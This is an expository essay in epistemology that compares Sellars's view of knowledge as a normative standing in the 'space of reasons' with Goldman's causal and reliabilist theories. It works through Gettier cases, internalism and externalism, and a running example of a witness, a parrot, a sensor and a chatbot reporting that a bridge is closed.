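# Whether knowledge is a normative standing or a causal relation, and how that bears on judging what AI systems say

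## Reasons, causes and the question of what knowing is

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, who has it and how people come by it. Epistemologists have long disagreed about what kind of fact a person states in saying that somebody knows something. Suppose a bridge is closed, and four sources produce the sentence "The bridge is closed." A witness who has just walked back from the barrier says it. A parrot caged by the road has picked up the words and squawks them whenever the barrier comes down. A sensor on the barrier makes them light up on a road sign, and a chatbot prints them in reply to a driver planning a route. If all four produce the sentence mostly when the bridge is closed, which of them knows that it is closed?

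Most people would say that the witness knows and the sensor doesn't, but they would disagree about why. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, his 1956 London lectures, Wilfrid Sellars placed knowing in the "space of reasons", the network of relations in which one claim justifies, supports or rules out another. On that view, to call the witness a knower is to give her the standing of someone who has made a claim, answers for it and has a right to it. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman looked instead to the processes that produce and sustain a belief. Reliabilists such as Goldman count a belief as justified when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs.

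### Justified true belief and the Gettier problem

Much of the twentieth-century discussion started from the definition that a person S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p. The truth condition is there because nobody can know what is false. Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to being sure than to thinking something likely. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right did not know it would. Textbooks often present this definition as the view philosophers had held since Plato. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls that "a convenient fiction", because the people who first spelled out the definition in the twentieth century were attacking it.

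Gettier (1963) made the lasting objection to defining knowledge as justified true belief in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that a person who is justified in believing one thing, and correctly deduces another from it, is justified in believing that as well. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it, but he does not know it.

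The same thing can happen at the bridge. Suppose the witness sees a barrier that a film crew has put up as a prop, while at the far end, out of her sight, the police have closed the bridge because of a cracked beam. She has a good reason to say the bridge is closed, and it is, but she is right by luck.

Philosophers call the task of repairing the definition the Gettier problem. An obvious repair is to add that the person must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This correctly excludes Smith's belief from knowledge, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a man looks across a park at a robot dog, too lifelike to tell from a real one, and believes that there is a dog in the field. His belief is true because a real dog happens to be lying out of view a few feet away, but he seems not to have inferred it from anything. No repair has won general acceptance. According to Hannon's *Knowledge,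 Concept of*, a growing number of philosophers have given up on the project, and some, following Timothy Williamson, treat knowledge as a basic notion and use it to explain belief and evidence.

Smith's belief is true by luck, and the coins that make it true had no part in producing it. From 1967 on, causal theorists held that Smith lacks knowledge only because this causal link is missing. But the case can also be explained by a fault in his standing, without mentioning causes. Smith's reason for his belief was a falsehood about Jones, and someone who knew this would tell him that he was not entitled to rely on it.

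### Causes and reasons, rules and regularities

A cause of a belief is whatever brought it about or keeps it going, while a reason for a belief is a consideration that counts in favour of its truth. Suppose a witness believes that a bridge is closed. Light from the barrier reached her eyes and set off events in her brain that caused her belief. If asked why she believes this, she will give her reasons, which are that the barrier is down and the police are turning cars back.

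A person can have a good reason for a belief but hold it on some other basis. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is dangerous out of superstition when a black cat crosses the street. Philosophers would say that she has propositional justification, because her evidence supports the belief, but that her belief lacks doxastic justification, because she bases it on the cat. A belief can also have a cause but no reason behind it. Goldman imagines a brain state that makes anyone in it believe that he is in it. When a surgeon induces this state in a patient, the patient suddenly and correctly believes that his brain is in that state, but hardly anyone would call his belief justified.

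Goldman concluded that any correct principle of justification must place some requirement on what causes the belief. Many who stress reasons could agree. If Ingrid's neighbour believes the area is dangerous because she has read the crime reports, then the reports are her reason, and reading them is presumably part of what caused her belief. So a belief can have both reasons and causes. The dispute is over whether a causal account, however detailed, leaves out something that makes the belief knowledge.

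Following a rule differs in a similar way from behaving regularly. Sellars pointed out that if following a rule meant only showing a regular pattern, thunder would be following a rule when it comes after lightning. In the serious sense, following a rule requires that the knowledge or belief that the circumstances are of a certain kind, and not just the circumstances themselves, help bring about the action. The parrot's squawk comes after the barrier much as thunder comes after lightning, except that the parrot had to acquire the habit.

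Mistakes make the difference easier to see. If the parrot squawks while the barrier is up, a generalisation about the parrot has an exception. If the witness says "The bridge is closed" while it is open, she is wrong and ought to take it back, and the norm against saying false things still holds. The sensor is an intermediate case. A technician will call it a fault if the sign is lit above an open bridge, but the standard of correctness belongs to the technician and the people who read the sign.

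### Three claims about the normativity of knowledge

Philosophers who call knowledge "normative" may mean any of three things, which differ a good deal in strength:

- **(a)** "Knows" is a term of appraisal. To call someone a knower is to rate her position favourably as well as to describe it.
- **(b)** Knowing requires entitlement, a right to the claim, and no description of causes captures it.
- **(c)** Only something that can give and ask for reasons has beliefs at all.

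Claim (a) is the easiest to accept. A. J. Ayer made "the right to be sure" a condition of knowing, in one of the definitions that Gettier later attacked. William Alston, in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, calls justification an evaluative concept, meaning that to call a belief justified is to imply that there is something satisfactory about holding it. On a stronger version of (a), "she knows" mainly expresses approval of her position and does not report a fact about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) contrasts this with realism, the view that whether someone knows is a matter of fact, independent of anyone's approval. A realist can still accept the mild form of (a), since a favourable rating can be correct.

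Claim (b) is much stronger. Sellars called it "a radical mistake" to think that facts about knowledge can be analysed completely into facts of other kinds, however many conditionals about what a person would do or say the analysis includes. He compared this mistake to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed error of defining "good" in terms of natural properties such as pleasantness.

Goldman shows how one can accept (a) and reject (b). He says on his first page that "justified" is a term of appraisal, and that any correct synonym would be one too. He wants the conditions under which a belief is justified, rather than a synonym, and he wants them stated in terms such as "causes" and "is true", with no mention of grounds, warrant or good reasons. His model is utilitarianism, which gives a condition for the ethical word "right" without using any ethical notions: an act is right if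 and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative open to the agent.

"Captures" in (b) is therefore ambiguous. (b) may mean that no causal vocabulary has the same meaning as "entitled", which Goldman can grant. Or it may mean that even the full set of causal facts would not settle who is entitled to what, which he denies. Sellars's remark is about analysis, so by itself it supports only the weaker reading, and a defender of (b) needs a further argument for the stronger one. The word "entitlement" does not distinguish the two camps either. Alston recounts that in a later book Goldman himself took calling a belief justified to imply that the believer has a right or entitlement to it, and used reliability to test whether a system of rules for justified belief is the right one.

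Claim (c) is about belief, so it applies before any question of justification arises. Robert Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, argues for it by comparing a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" at red things with a person who reliably makes the same noise in the same circumstances. Both are equally reliable, but only the person applies the concept red. Brandom attributes the difference to the person's practical grasp of what follows from "that's red" and what would be evidence for it, which he takes to be necessary for understanding and therefore for belief. Similarly, a twenty-month-old who clearly says "The house is on fire" has not claimed that it is. His seven-year-old sister, saying the same words, has made that claim because she knows that the family should get out and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence.

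If Brandom is right, the parrot by the bridge fails the second condition of the old definition, belief, so the question of whether it meets the third does not arise. He does allow that someone who can reason in this way may know particular things for which she has no reasons to offer. But his position implies that, strictly speaking, animals without language have no beliefs, only states that resemble them. Anyone who thinks that a dog believes its dinner is in the bowl therefore has grounds for rejecting (c). Goldman lists "believes that" among the expressions that involve no epistemic notions, which suggests that he takes belief to be a psychological matter that one can settle without asking about reasons.

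One could also accept (c) but deny that it decides who knows. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge does not require belief. In his example, a man thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets many answers right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, because he once learned them and never forgot. Most philosophers resist the example. Some say he tacitly believes the answer, and others say he does not know it.

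The claims are also independent in other ways. A philosopher can hold that only reasoners have beliefs, and that reliability alone determines which of their true beliefs are knowledge. This accepts (c) and rejects (b). Another can allow that dogs have beliefs but hold that knowing requires an entitlement that no causal account supplies. An argument for one of the three claims is therefore not an argument for the others. In particular, the near-platitude that "knows" is a word of praise does not show that no machine could have a belief, though it is easy to infer one from the other.

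### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers on both sides of this division also disagree about whether justification is internal. Internalists about justification hold that what a person is justified in believing depends wholly on factors internal to her, so that two internally identical people are justified in believing the same things. Externalists deny this. Internal factors are usually defined in one of two ways. Accessibilists count what the person can find out by reflection or introspection, while mentalists count her mental life, whether or not she can inspect all of it. In a parallel dispute about knowledge, internalists say that knowing requires an internal condition of this kind, such as having good enough reasons available on reflection, and externalists say that it does not. Someone who thinks that knowledge does not require justification can be an externalist about knowledge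 and an internalist about justification.

The standard test case is Laurence BonJour's from 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* reproduces. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against his having this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour expected readers to agree that the belief is not justified. In 2020 Amia Srinivasan answered with a case that supports the opposite verdict. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist against Arabs, though she cannot point to anything he did. He is racist, and she picked up subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified.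 Neither Norman nor Nour can give a reason for the belief, so an internalist who accepts Srinivasan's verdict has to find some relevant inner difference between them.

Philosophers are still divided. PhilPeople's *Epistemic justification*, the results page for one question of a 2020 survey with 1,621 respondents, shows that 51% accept or lean towards externalism about justification and 36% internalism.

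Internalism and (b) are different views. A mentalist might describe the relevant mental states in plain psychological terms and hold that they determine what is justified. This would be internalism without (b) in its stronger reading. Some externalists describe justification in terms of duty, and argue that a person can break an epistemic duty through no fault of her own.

### How a chatbot comes to print the sentence

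A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. For example, after "The bridge is", the model might give "closed" a probability of 0.6 and "open" 0.3. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set by training. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, accurate or not. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on more selective material, such as examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing replies, or tasks whose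 results a program can check. This makes the model more likely to answer the user's question and follow instructions, and developers also use it to try to reduce falsehoods.

Neither stage of training connects the model to a bridge that closed this morning. If the chatbot reports the closure correctly, and not by luck, software has probably fetched a recent traffic notice and added it to the text the model is continuing. Without such a notice, the chatbot's sentence reflects older text about the bridge, or only the usual form of replies to such questions. The parrot and the sensor each have one fixed link to the barrier, but the chatbot's link changes from one occasion to the next, so anyone judging it by its reliability first has to decide which occasions to count together.

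The chatbot can also do something Brandom's parrot could not, which is to supply evidence for its claim and a consequence of it. If the driver asks how it knows, it may print that the county's traffic page lists the bridge as closed until Friday, and that the detour adds ten minutes. It produces these statements token by token, just as it produced the original sentence, and Brandom's comparison of the parrot with the human reporter does not settle whether printing them amounts to giving a reason.

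## Sellars in 1956 on what gives an observation report its authority

The witness at the bridge sees that it is closed and reports this without inferring it from other beliefs. Reports like hers are a problem for anyone who thinks knowledge is a normative standing that depends on reasons, because she seems to need no reason beyond having looked. Empiricists valued such reports for the same feature. They held that the chain of support must end in experience, since it would never end if every belief needed support from another belief. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars agrees that people know things by looking, without inference, but denies that anyone could know such a thing while knowing nothing else.

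### Sense data and the Myth of the Given

A penny seen at an angle looks elliptical although it is round. C. D. Broad, whom Sellars quotes, found it hard to understand why the penny should look elliptical, rather than some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the viewer's mind. Sense-datum theorists concluded that the viewer is aware of a private item, the sense datum, which really has the shape or colour that the object only seems to have. They also thought that, although a person can always be mistaken about a penny, she can hardly be mistaken about the patch in her own experience, so knowledge of sense data could be the foundation for all other knowledge.

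But a red patch is a particular thing, and what people know and use as evidence are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. So the theorist has to say that sensing the patch brings with it the knowledge that it is red. In section 6 Sellars argues that classical sense-datum theorists are then stuck with three claims that cannot all be true:

- **A.** If a person senses a red sense content, she knows, without inferring it, that this content is red.
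- **B.** Nobody has to learn how to sense sense contents.
- **C.** People have to learn before they can know that a thing is of a certain kind, for example that it is red.

If A and B are true, a newborn baby who has learned nothing can know that something is red, which C rules out.

If sense-datum theorists give up A, sensing no longer counts as knowledge, though it may still be necessary for knowledge. If they give up B, sense data lose their connection with ordinary sensations such as itches and tickles. If they give up C, they have to say that people can classify things without having learned to, which most empiricists have been unwilling to say. Sellars thinks the theorists treated two different ideas as one. The first, from the scientific explanation of perception, is that there are sensations, which babies and animals have too, and without which nobody would see anything. The second,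 from epistemology, is that there are inner episodes of knowing that something is red, and that these provide the evidence for all other empirical claims. But sensations can be necessary for perception without being evidence for anything.

The triad refutes only someone who accepts C. A philosopher who believes in inborn knowledge of colours can reject C and keep the other two. Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, finds the argument puzzling enough to need reconstructing, and looks for part of Sellars's case in an earlier paper, *Is There a Synthetic A Priori?*

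Sellars does support C later in the 1956 essay. If a child can learn the word "red" from being shown red things only because she notices that they are red, or that they resemble one another, then she already has the awareness that the lesson was supposed to explain. Sellars says that Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about how people come to think of colour in general, but all assumed that just having a sensation of a specific shade makes a person aware of it as that shade. He proposes instead that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair", a view he calls psychological nominalism. One objection is that babies and pigeons sort colours without language. Sellars can accept that they do, since for him responding differently to red and green things is not yet being aware that they are red or green. But this reply depends heavily on how he uses "aware", and someone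 who thinks that a pigeon is aware of red in a sense that matters for knowledge will find little here to change her mind.

Philosophers have treated sense data, physical objects, first principles and much else as what Sellars calls the Given. In section 32 he attacks one form of the Myth of the Given, the belief that there must be a layer of facts that people know without inference, that they can know without knowing anything else, and that ultimately settle all other factual questions. Sellars holds that a person can know something without inferring it and yet be unable to know it unless she knows other things as well. Most philosophers had assumed that if one piece of knowledge depends on another, the first must be inferred from the second, and Sellars thinks this assumption is part of the Myth.

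Commentators disagree about how central this question of foundations is. Timm Triplett and Willem deVries put it first in their guide to the essay. Hicks, in *Sellars, Price, and the Myth of the Given*, says Sellars's main target is an assumption about where concepts come from, namely that an inborn capacity for sensory experience already amounts to thinking about what is present. The essay supports both readings, and they are compatible, because if sensation alone cannot give a child the concept red, it cannot give her the knowledge that something is red either.

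### Why "looks green" depends on "is green"

Sellars uses a story about John, who sells neckties, to answer a defender of the Given who might retreat from "This is green" to "This looks green". The defender's thought is that even if a tie turns out to be blue, it surely looks green to me now. John has learned the colour words in the usual way, but has only looked at things in standard conditions. After electric light is installed in his shop, he offers a customer, Jim, a tie he takes to be green. Jim takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties. When Jim finds that unlikely, John protests that they saw that the tie was green in the shop. Jim replies that they did not, because nobody can see what isn't so.

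After this, John stops himself from saying "green" in the shop and says "blue" instead, but he is stating a conclusion, not reporting what he sees. He learns only later to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

Sellars thinks that when John learns to say the tie "looks green", he learns to withhold endorsement, not to report a new and more modest fact. John's experience contains, so to speak, the claim that the tie is green. Someone who says that John *sees* that the tie is green ascribes this claim to his experience and endorses it, while someone who says that the tie *looks* green to him only ascribes it. "Looks green" is therefore safer because it commits the speaker to less, not because it describes something more basic than a green tie.

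Sellars finds some support for this in the fact that a tie can look red without looking scarlet, crimson or any other definite shade. If looking red meant having a red patch in one's experience, the patch would have to be some definite shade. But if the experience involves a claim, the claim can leave the shade unspecified, just as someone can believe that Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing that it is any particular number of feet tall.

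Sellars argues that understanding "looks green" requires first understanding "is green", and also requires knowing when colours can be judged by sight. He accepts as a necessary truth that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions, but only because "standard conditions" means conditions in which things look the way they are. The formula therefore can't define "red" in terms of looks. He concludes that a person has the concept green only if she has many other concepts, including concepts of the conditions in which to judge colours.

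The story does not fit this conclusion perfectly. Before electric lighting, John named the colours of his stock every evening while his colleagues nodded, but he apparently did not know that some conditions are bad for judging colours. If having the concept green requires knowing which conditions are good, it is doubtful that he had it. Sellars also concedes that his account is incomplete, because it does not explain what seeing a green tie and merely seeming to see one have in common besides the claim. He returns to this later in the essay.

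### Reliability and the recognition of reliability

"2 + 2 = 4" is credible whoever says it, but the credibility of "This is green" depends on the circumstances in which someone says it. Sellars asks how those circumstances could give the report authority. One traditional answer is that the speaker has correctly followed the rules for using "this", "is" and "green". But someone who follows a rule in the strict sense acts on knowledge or belief about the circumstances, so the speaker would already have to be aware that the thing is green. That awareness would need its own authority, which brings back the Given.

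He then tries what H. H. Price had called the "thermometer view". On this view, a report expresses observational knowledge when it manifests a tendency to say "This is green" if and only if the speaker is looking at a green object in standard conditions. This requires no earlier awareness, but Sellars thinks it is only half of what is needed. He sets two conditions:

- **Reliability.** The report must be a reliable sign of green things, so that people can infer from it that something green is there.
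- **Recognition.** The speaker must know that reports of this kind are reliable signs of green things.

Reliability gives the report its authority. For Sellars, a report can be correct without being an action that the speaker was right to perform. It only has to belong to a general way of behaving that a community can reasonably encourage. The speaker must also recognize the report's authority, which Sellars calls the decisive hurdle. She must be able to infer from her own utterance that something green is in front of her, though she does not have to make the inference. The sensor on the barrier can meet the reliability condition, while the witness meets both conditions if she knows that she can tell whether a barrier is down.

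Sellars says "we have seen" that the speaker must recognise the authority of her report, but the nearest he comes to arguing for this recognition condition is in section 32, where he sets out how traditional empiricists reason. They held that a statement expressing knowledge must not only be credible, but must be made in a way that involves its credibility. Sellars therefore takes the premise from the people he is attacking. He can fairly use it against them, but his argument gives a reliabilist, who never held the premise, no reason to adopt it.

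The condition is also hard to meet. A four-year-old who sees that the traffic light is green probably has no opinion about how reliable her own statements are, but most people would say she knows it is green. Sellars would have to say that she does not know it yet, and that her words only resemble those of someone who does.

### The threatened regress

Empiricists had supposed that people first observe particular things and then generalise. If the recognition condition is right, nobody can observe that a particular thing is green without already knowing something general. This seems to lead to a regress:

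1. To know by looking that this is green, Jones must know that his reports of green are reliable.
2. He can know this only from past cases in which he reported green and something green was there.
3. To know about those cases now, he must have known about them by observation at the time.
4. By step 1, he could not have known about them by observation unless he already knew that his reports were reliable.

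Step 4 leads back to step 2 with an earlier set of cases. Repeating the steps eventually requires cases from before Jones was born, so nobody could ever have made a first observation.

Sellars rejects step 3. Jones must now be able to cite the past cases as evidence, so he must know, and remember, that they occurred, but he need not have known it at the time. As a child he acquired habits of saying "green" around green things, which produced utterances that sounded like observation reports but did not express knowledge. Once he has learned enough, he can use those utterances as evidence that his reports are reliable.

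Whether Sellars's account works depends on what memory can do. Jones can remember that a tie was green even if he could not have known it at the time, though this sounds odd because people usually remember what they once knew. Suppose a woman remembers a big red thing with a ladder outside her house when she was two. She now knows, partly from memory, that it was a fire engine, though at two she had no idea what a fire engine was. In a note added to the 1963 reprint, Sellars explained that he had something like this in mind. He held that a person can know a past fact directly even if she could not conceptualise it when it was present. For this to happen, she must have retained something from the earlier time that she can later bring under concepts. Sensations therefore have a role in his account as part of what makes such memories possible, though still not as evidence.

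The fire engine is an easier case than Jones's, however, because a two-year-old may already have some concept of big things and red things, while on Sellars's account Jones started with no such concepts.

A circle remains even without the regress. Jones's knowledge that this is green depends on his general knowledge that his reports are reliable, which depends in turn on particular cases. Sellars accepts this. Other empirical claims rest on observation reports as their evidence, and observation reports rest on general knowledge because they would not express knowledge without it. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a starting point. In his view, empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself, and people can question any of its claims, though not all at once.

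I think the reply shows that the two conditions are consistent with each other, and that people could satisfy both without having observed anything before they were born. It explains learning less well. A child seems to need the concepts, the general truth and the remembered cases more or less together, and Sellars says little about how she gets from her early habits to having all three.

### Sections 36 and 5: the space of reasons

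Sellars also has a more general reason for thinking that the regress rests on a mistake. In section 36 he says that to characterise a state as knowing is to place it in the space of reasons, of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically. The mistake is to treat Jones's knowledge as an event that could only have come from earlier events of the same kind. By comparison, to call a woman a qualified driver is to say what she may do, and her practice drives helped to qualify her even though she was not yet qualified when she made them. Similarly, Jones's early utterances can support his standing as a knower now without having had that standing themselves.

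McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, connects this passage with the remark in section 5 about the "radical mistake" of analysing epistemic facts into facts of other kinds. As McDowell notes, Sellars is making a promise at that point, and the argument has to come later. (McDowell and Brandom both build on section 36, though they disagree about what experience contributes to perceptual knowledge.)

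Sellars's comparison with the naturalistic fallacy in ethics suggests one argument for that remark. G. E. Moore pointed out that, whatever natural property someone proposes as the definition of "good", people can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good. Likewise, someone who knows exactly how reliable Jones is can still sensibly ask whether Jones is entitled to his claim. But the fact that such a question can be asked shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is.

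The necktie story suggests another argument, which is weak by itself. The argument is that "sees" and "knows" endorse a claim, and endorsing is not describing. But to endorse the claim that the tie is green is just to say that the tie is green, which is an ordinary description. If anything in "John knows that the tie is green" is not descriptive, it is the part about John's right to the claim. So the case for the claim in section 5 depends on the recognition condition and on what being able to justify a claim involves.

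### Entry, inference and exit

Sellars had described some of the abilities involved in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* dates to 1954, with an expanded version in 1963. He compares sentences to positions in a game, and distinguishes three ways of getting into, around and out of them:

- **Entry.** The witness sees the lowered barrier and responds with "The barrier is down."
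- **Inference.** She goes from "The barrier is down" to "The bridge is closed."
- **Exit.** She goes from "I shall turn back" to turning back.

Strictly, he reserves the word "move" for inference, which begins and ends inside the game, and calls the other two "transitions". A word gets its meaning from its role in the whole system. For "red" to mean what it does, people must respond to red things with it and also be ready to infer that a red thing is coloured and is not green. Sellars makes a related point about translation in the 1956 essay. An English speaker learns from "'Rot' means red" that "rot" does in German what "red" does in English. The sentence does not state a relation between a word and a colour, any more than "'und' means and" states a relation between a word and some object called And.

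Sellars argues that learning a language can't consist in learning to obey its rules, because the learner would first have to understand the sentences that state them. She would need another language for that, with rules of its own, and so on without end. But she must do more than conform to the rules by accident. Sellars's solution is pattern-governed behaviour, which he illustrates with a bee's dance. Natural selection has favoured bees that move in this way, so each turn occurs because of its place in the dance, although no bee intends to perform the whole. Training can play the same role for a child, so that she says things because of their place in the language without intending the whole pattern.

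In *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Auerbach quotes Sellars's 1974 definition of pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to behave that way and extinguished tendencies to behave otherwise, not because whoever produces it intends the pattern. Auerbach takes this to show that following a rule requires no such intention. In the strict sense Sellars used in 1956, however, a child whose behaviour is only pattern-governed conforms to the rule because of her training but does not follow it.

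The child's utterances can still be correct or incorrect. Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from standards for how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but striking is not an action, and the owner is responsible for repairing a clock that strikes late. Similarly, the child ought to respond to green things with "green", and her parents are responsible for teaching her to do so. They can follow a rule in the strict sense because they already know which things are green. Later she learns to correct herself and others.

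Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the nature of these moves and transitions. The concept of pattern-governed behaviour does not explain it either. Reinforcement also shapes a rat's route through a maze, and the definition is not restricted to people or to language, so pattern-governed behaviour cannot be what makes a step from one sentence to another an inference. Sellars can add that speakers can criticise such steps as good or bad, but then he is explaining inference partly in terms of correctness rather than in terms of training alone.

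### How Sellars could also be a naturalist

A few pages after section 36, Sellars writes that, in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things", although that section might suggest he thinks science leaves something out. He is even prepared to say, speaking as a philosopher, that the common-sense world of physical objects in space and time is unreal. John's tie would then not really be blue, though Sellars adds that it is incorrect to say so within the everyday framework, except to make a philosophical point about that framework.

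The qualification about describing and explaining matters because, if calling someone a knower does not describe her, it does not compete with a scientific description. James O'Shea develops this point in *Wilfrid Sellars: Naturalism with a Normative Turn* (2007). On his reading, norms are conceptually irreducible but causally reducible, a pairing he draws from Sellars's remarks in the early 1950s about "ought" and "is".

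Norms are conceptually irreducible because no statement about what people do, or would do, means the same as a statement about what they ought to do. They are causally reducible because someone can explain why people behave as they do, including why they talk about what they ought to do, without making any "ought" claims herself. For example, an anthropologist visiting John's shop could explain why he calls a tie green, why his colleagues nod, and why they would object if he called it purple. She would need to describe their training, their habits and the standard to which they hold one another, but she would not have to hold John to that standard herself. Her explanation would leave out the verdict that he is entitled to his claim, but that verdict is not a further cause of their behavior.

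This makes sections 5 and 36 compatible with Sellars's view of science. It also explains how his followers could split into a "left wing" that stresses the irreducibility of norms and a "right wing" that stresses the authority of science, and how both can quote him in support.

But conceptual irreducibility is only the weaker reading of claim (b), and Goldman can grant it. Causal reducibility is a thesis about explaining behaviour. Neither thesis settles whether two people with the same training, history and surroundings could differ in what they are entitled to claim. A reliabilist could therefore accept all of O'Shea's reading and still look for the causal conditions under which a belief is justified.

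## Causal and reliability theories of knowledge from 1967

Alvin Goldman looked for such conditions for more than a decade, and proposed different ones in 1967, 1976 and 1979.

### The causal condition of 1967

Goldman's *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967) begins with Gettier's other example. Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. He doesn't know where another friend, Brown, is, but picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and has been driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true because of where Brown is, but Brown's location had no influence on that belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known that his conclusion was true.

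Goldman concluded that a person knows an empirical fact if and only if the fact is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with the person's believing it. Perception and memory are appropriate connections. So is a longer causal chain, if the person correctly reconstructs its important links by warranted inferences. Suppose someone sees solidified lava around the countryside and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. He knows this if the lava came from the eruption. But suppose someone had removed all the original lava, and a century later a man who had never heard of the eruption put down fresh lava to make it look as if there had been one. The observer then does not know that the mountain erupted, although he is right and his evidence looks the same.

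As expected, the condition also implies that the man in the park and the witness who sees a film crew's barrier lack knowledge, since the real dog had no part in his belief and the police closure had no part in hers. It does allow for knowledge of the future. If a friend says on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he does, his intention caused both the trip and the listener's belief. Goldman accepts a common cause of this kind as a causal connection.

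Goldman requires the believer to reconstruct the causal chain correctly, because a chain can produce a true belief by accident. Suppose a reporter sees something happen and files an accurate story, but the newspaper mistakenly adds a "not" when printing it. A reader overlooks the "not" and believes what the reporter wrote. The event caused his belief, but Goldman denies that he knows it happened, because he wrongly thinks the newspaper printed the story as written.

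This requirement keeps part of the older view. For Goldman, an inference is warranted when its premises strongly confirm its conclusion, and confirmation is a relation between claims in the space of reasons. So in 1967 he had replaced reasons with causes only for perception and memory.

Goldman broke with tradition more sharply by denying that a knower must be able to cite evidence. Suppose a man once read in an encyclopedia that Lincoln was born in 1809. He has forgotten the encyclopedia and has no other evidence for the date, but Goldman says he still knows it, because memory has preserved what he learned. Sellars, who tied knowing to being able to justify what one says, would require the man to have a reason. Most people in his position could say that they usually remember dates correctly. But someone who had never thought about her memory might not be able to give that reason, even though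 she would remember the date just as well.

### Telling things apart

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) gave up the causal condition because of a case in which a driver sees a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but most people would say he does not know it is a barn. Goldman proposed instead that a person knows something by perception only if she can tell the actual situation apart from any relevant alternative in which her belief would be false. For example, Sam sees Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy, and correctly takes her to be Judy. If he would also have taken Trudy for Judy, and meeting Trudy was a relevant possibility, he does not know that he has seen Judy.

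The alternative must also look the same to him in the respects that produce his belief. Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. He would mistake a wolf for a dog, but a wolf looks nothing like a dachshund, so he can still know that the dachshund is a dog. Goldman left open which alternatives are relevant, and critics have challenged him on this ever since.

Goldman supported the new account by remarking that it is tempting to say a door with an electric eye "knows" that someone is coming, but very odd to say that it has good reasons for thinking so, or the right to be sure. He inferred that the concept of knowledge grew out of a basic ability animals share to tell things apart, such as predator and prey. But metaphors are poor evidence for this. People also say that a jammed door "refuses" to open, and they don't conclude that refusing is basically a matter of not moving.

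### Process reliabilism

In his 1979 paper, Goldman turned to justification, which he now counted as necessary for knowing. He first showed how easily attempts to state its conditions in non-epistemic terms fail. On one such principle, a belief is justified if the believer finds it indubitable. If "indubitable" means that she has no grounds for doubt, the principle uses the kind of term it was supposed to explain. If it means that she is psychologically unable to doubt the belief, a fanatic's beliefs would count as justified.

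Goldman thought such principles fail because they ignore what causes the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce false beliefs much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the processes that cause it. This also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it far away, because people make fewer mistakes when they look from close up.

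Reasoning needs a different test, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. His theory then has two main clauses:

- **Without beliefs as inputs.** If a belief results directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, it is justified.
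- **With beliefs as inputs.** If a belief results directly from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, and those beliefs are justified, it is justified.

The theory is not circular, even though its second clause contains the word "justified". One can define "ancestor" in the same way, by saying that a person's parents are her ancestors and so are the parents of her ancestors. The witness's belief that the barrier is down falls under the first clause. Her belief that the bridge is closed falls under the second, because she infers it from her belief about the barrier.

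Long chains of reasoning pose a difficulty. If each of ten successive inferences has an independent 90% chance of preserving truth, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. Yet each step may be reliable enough by itself, so the second clause would still count the final belief as justified. Goldman recognised the problem and replied that he was describing the ordinary concept of justification, which people had formed without noticing the problem.

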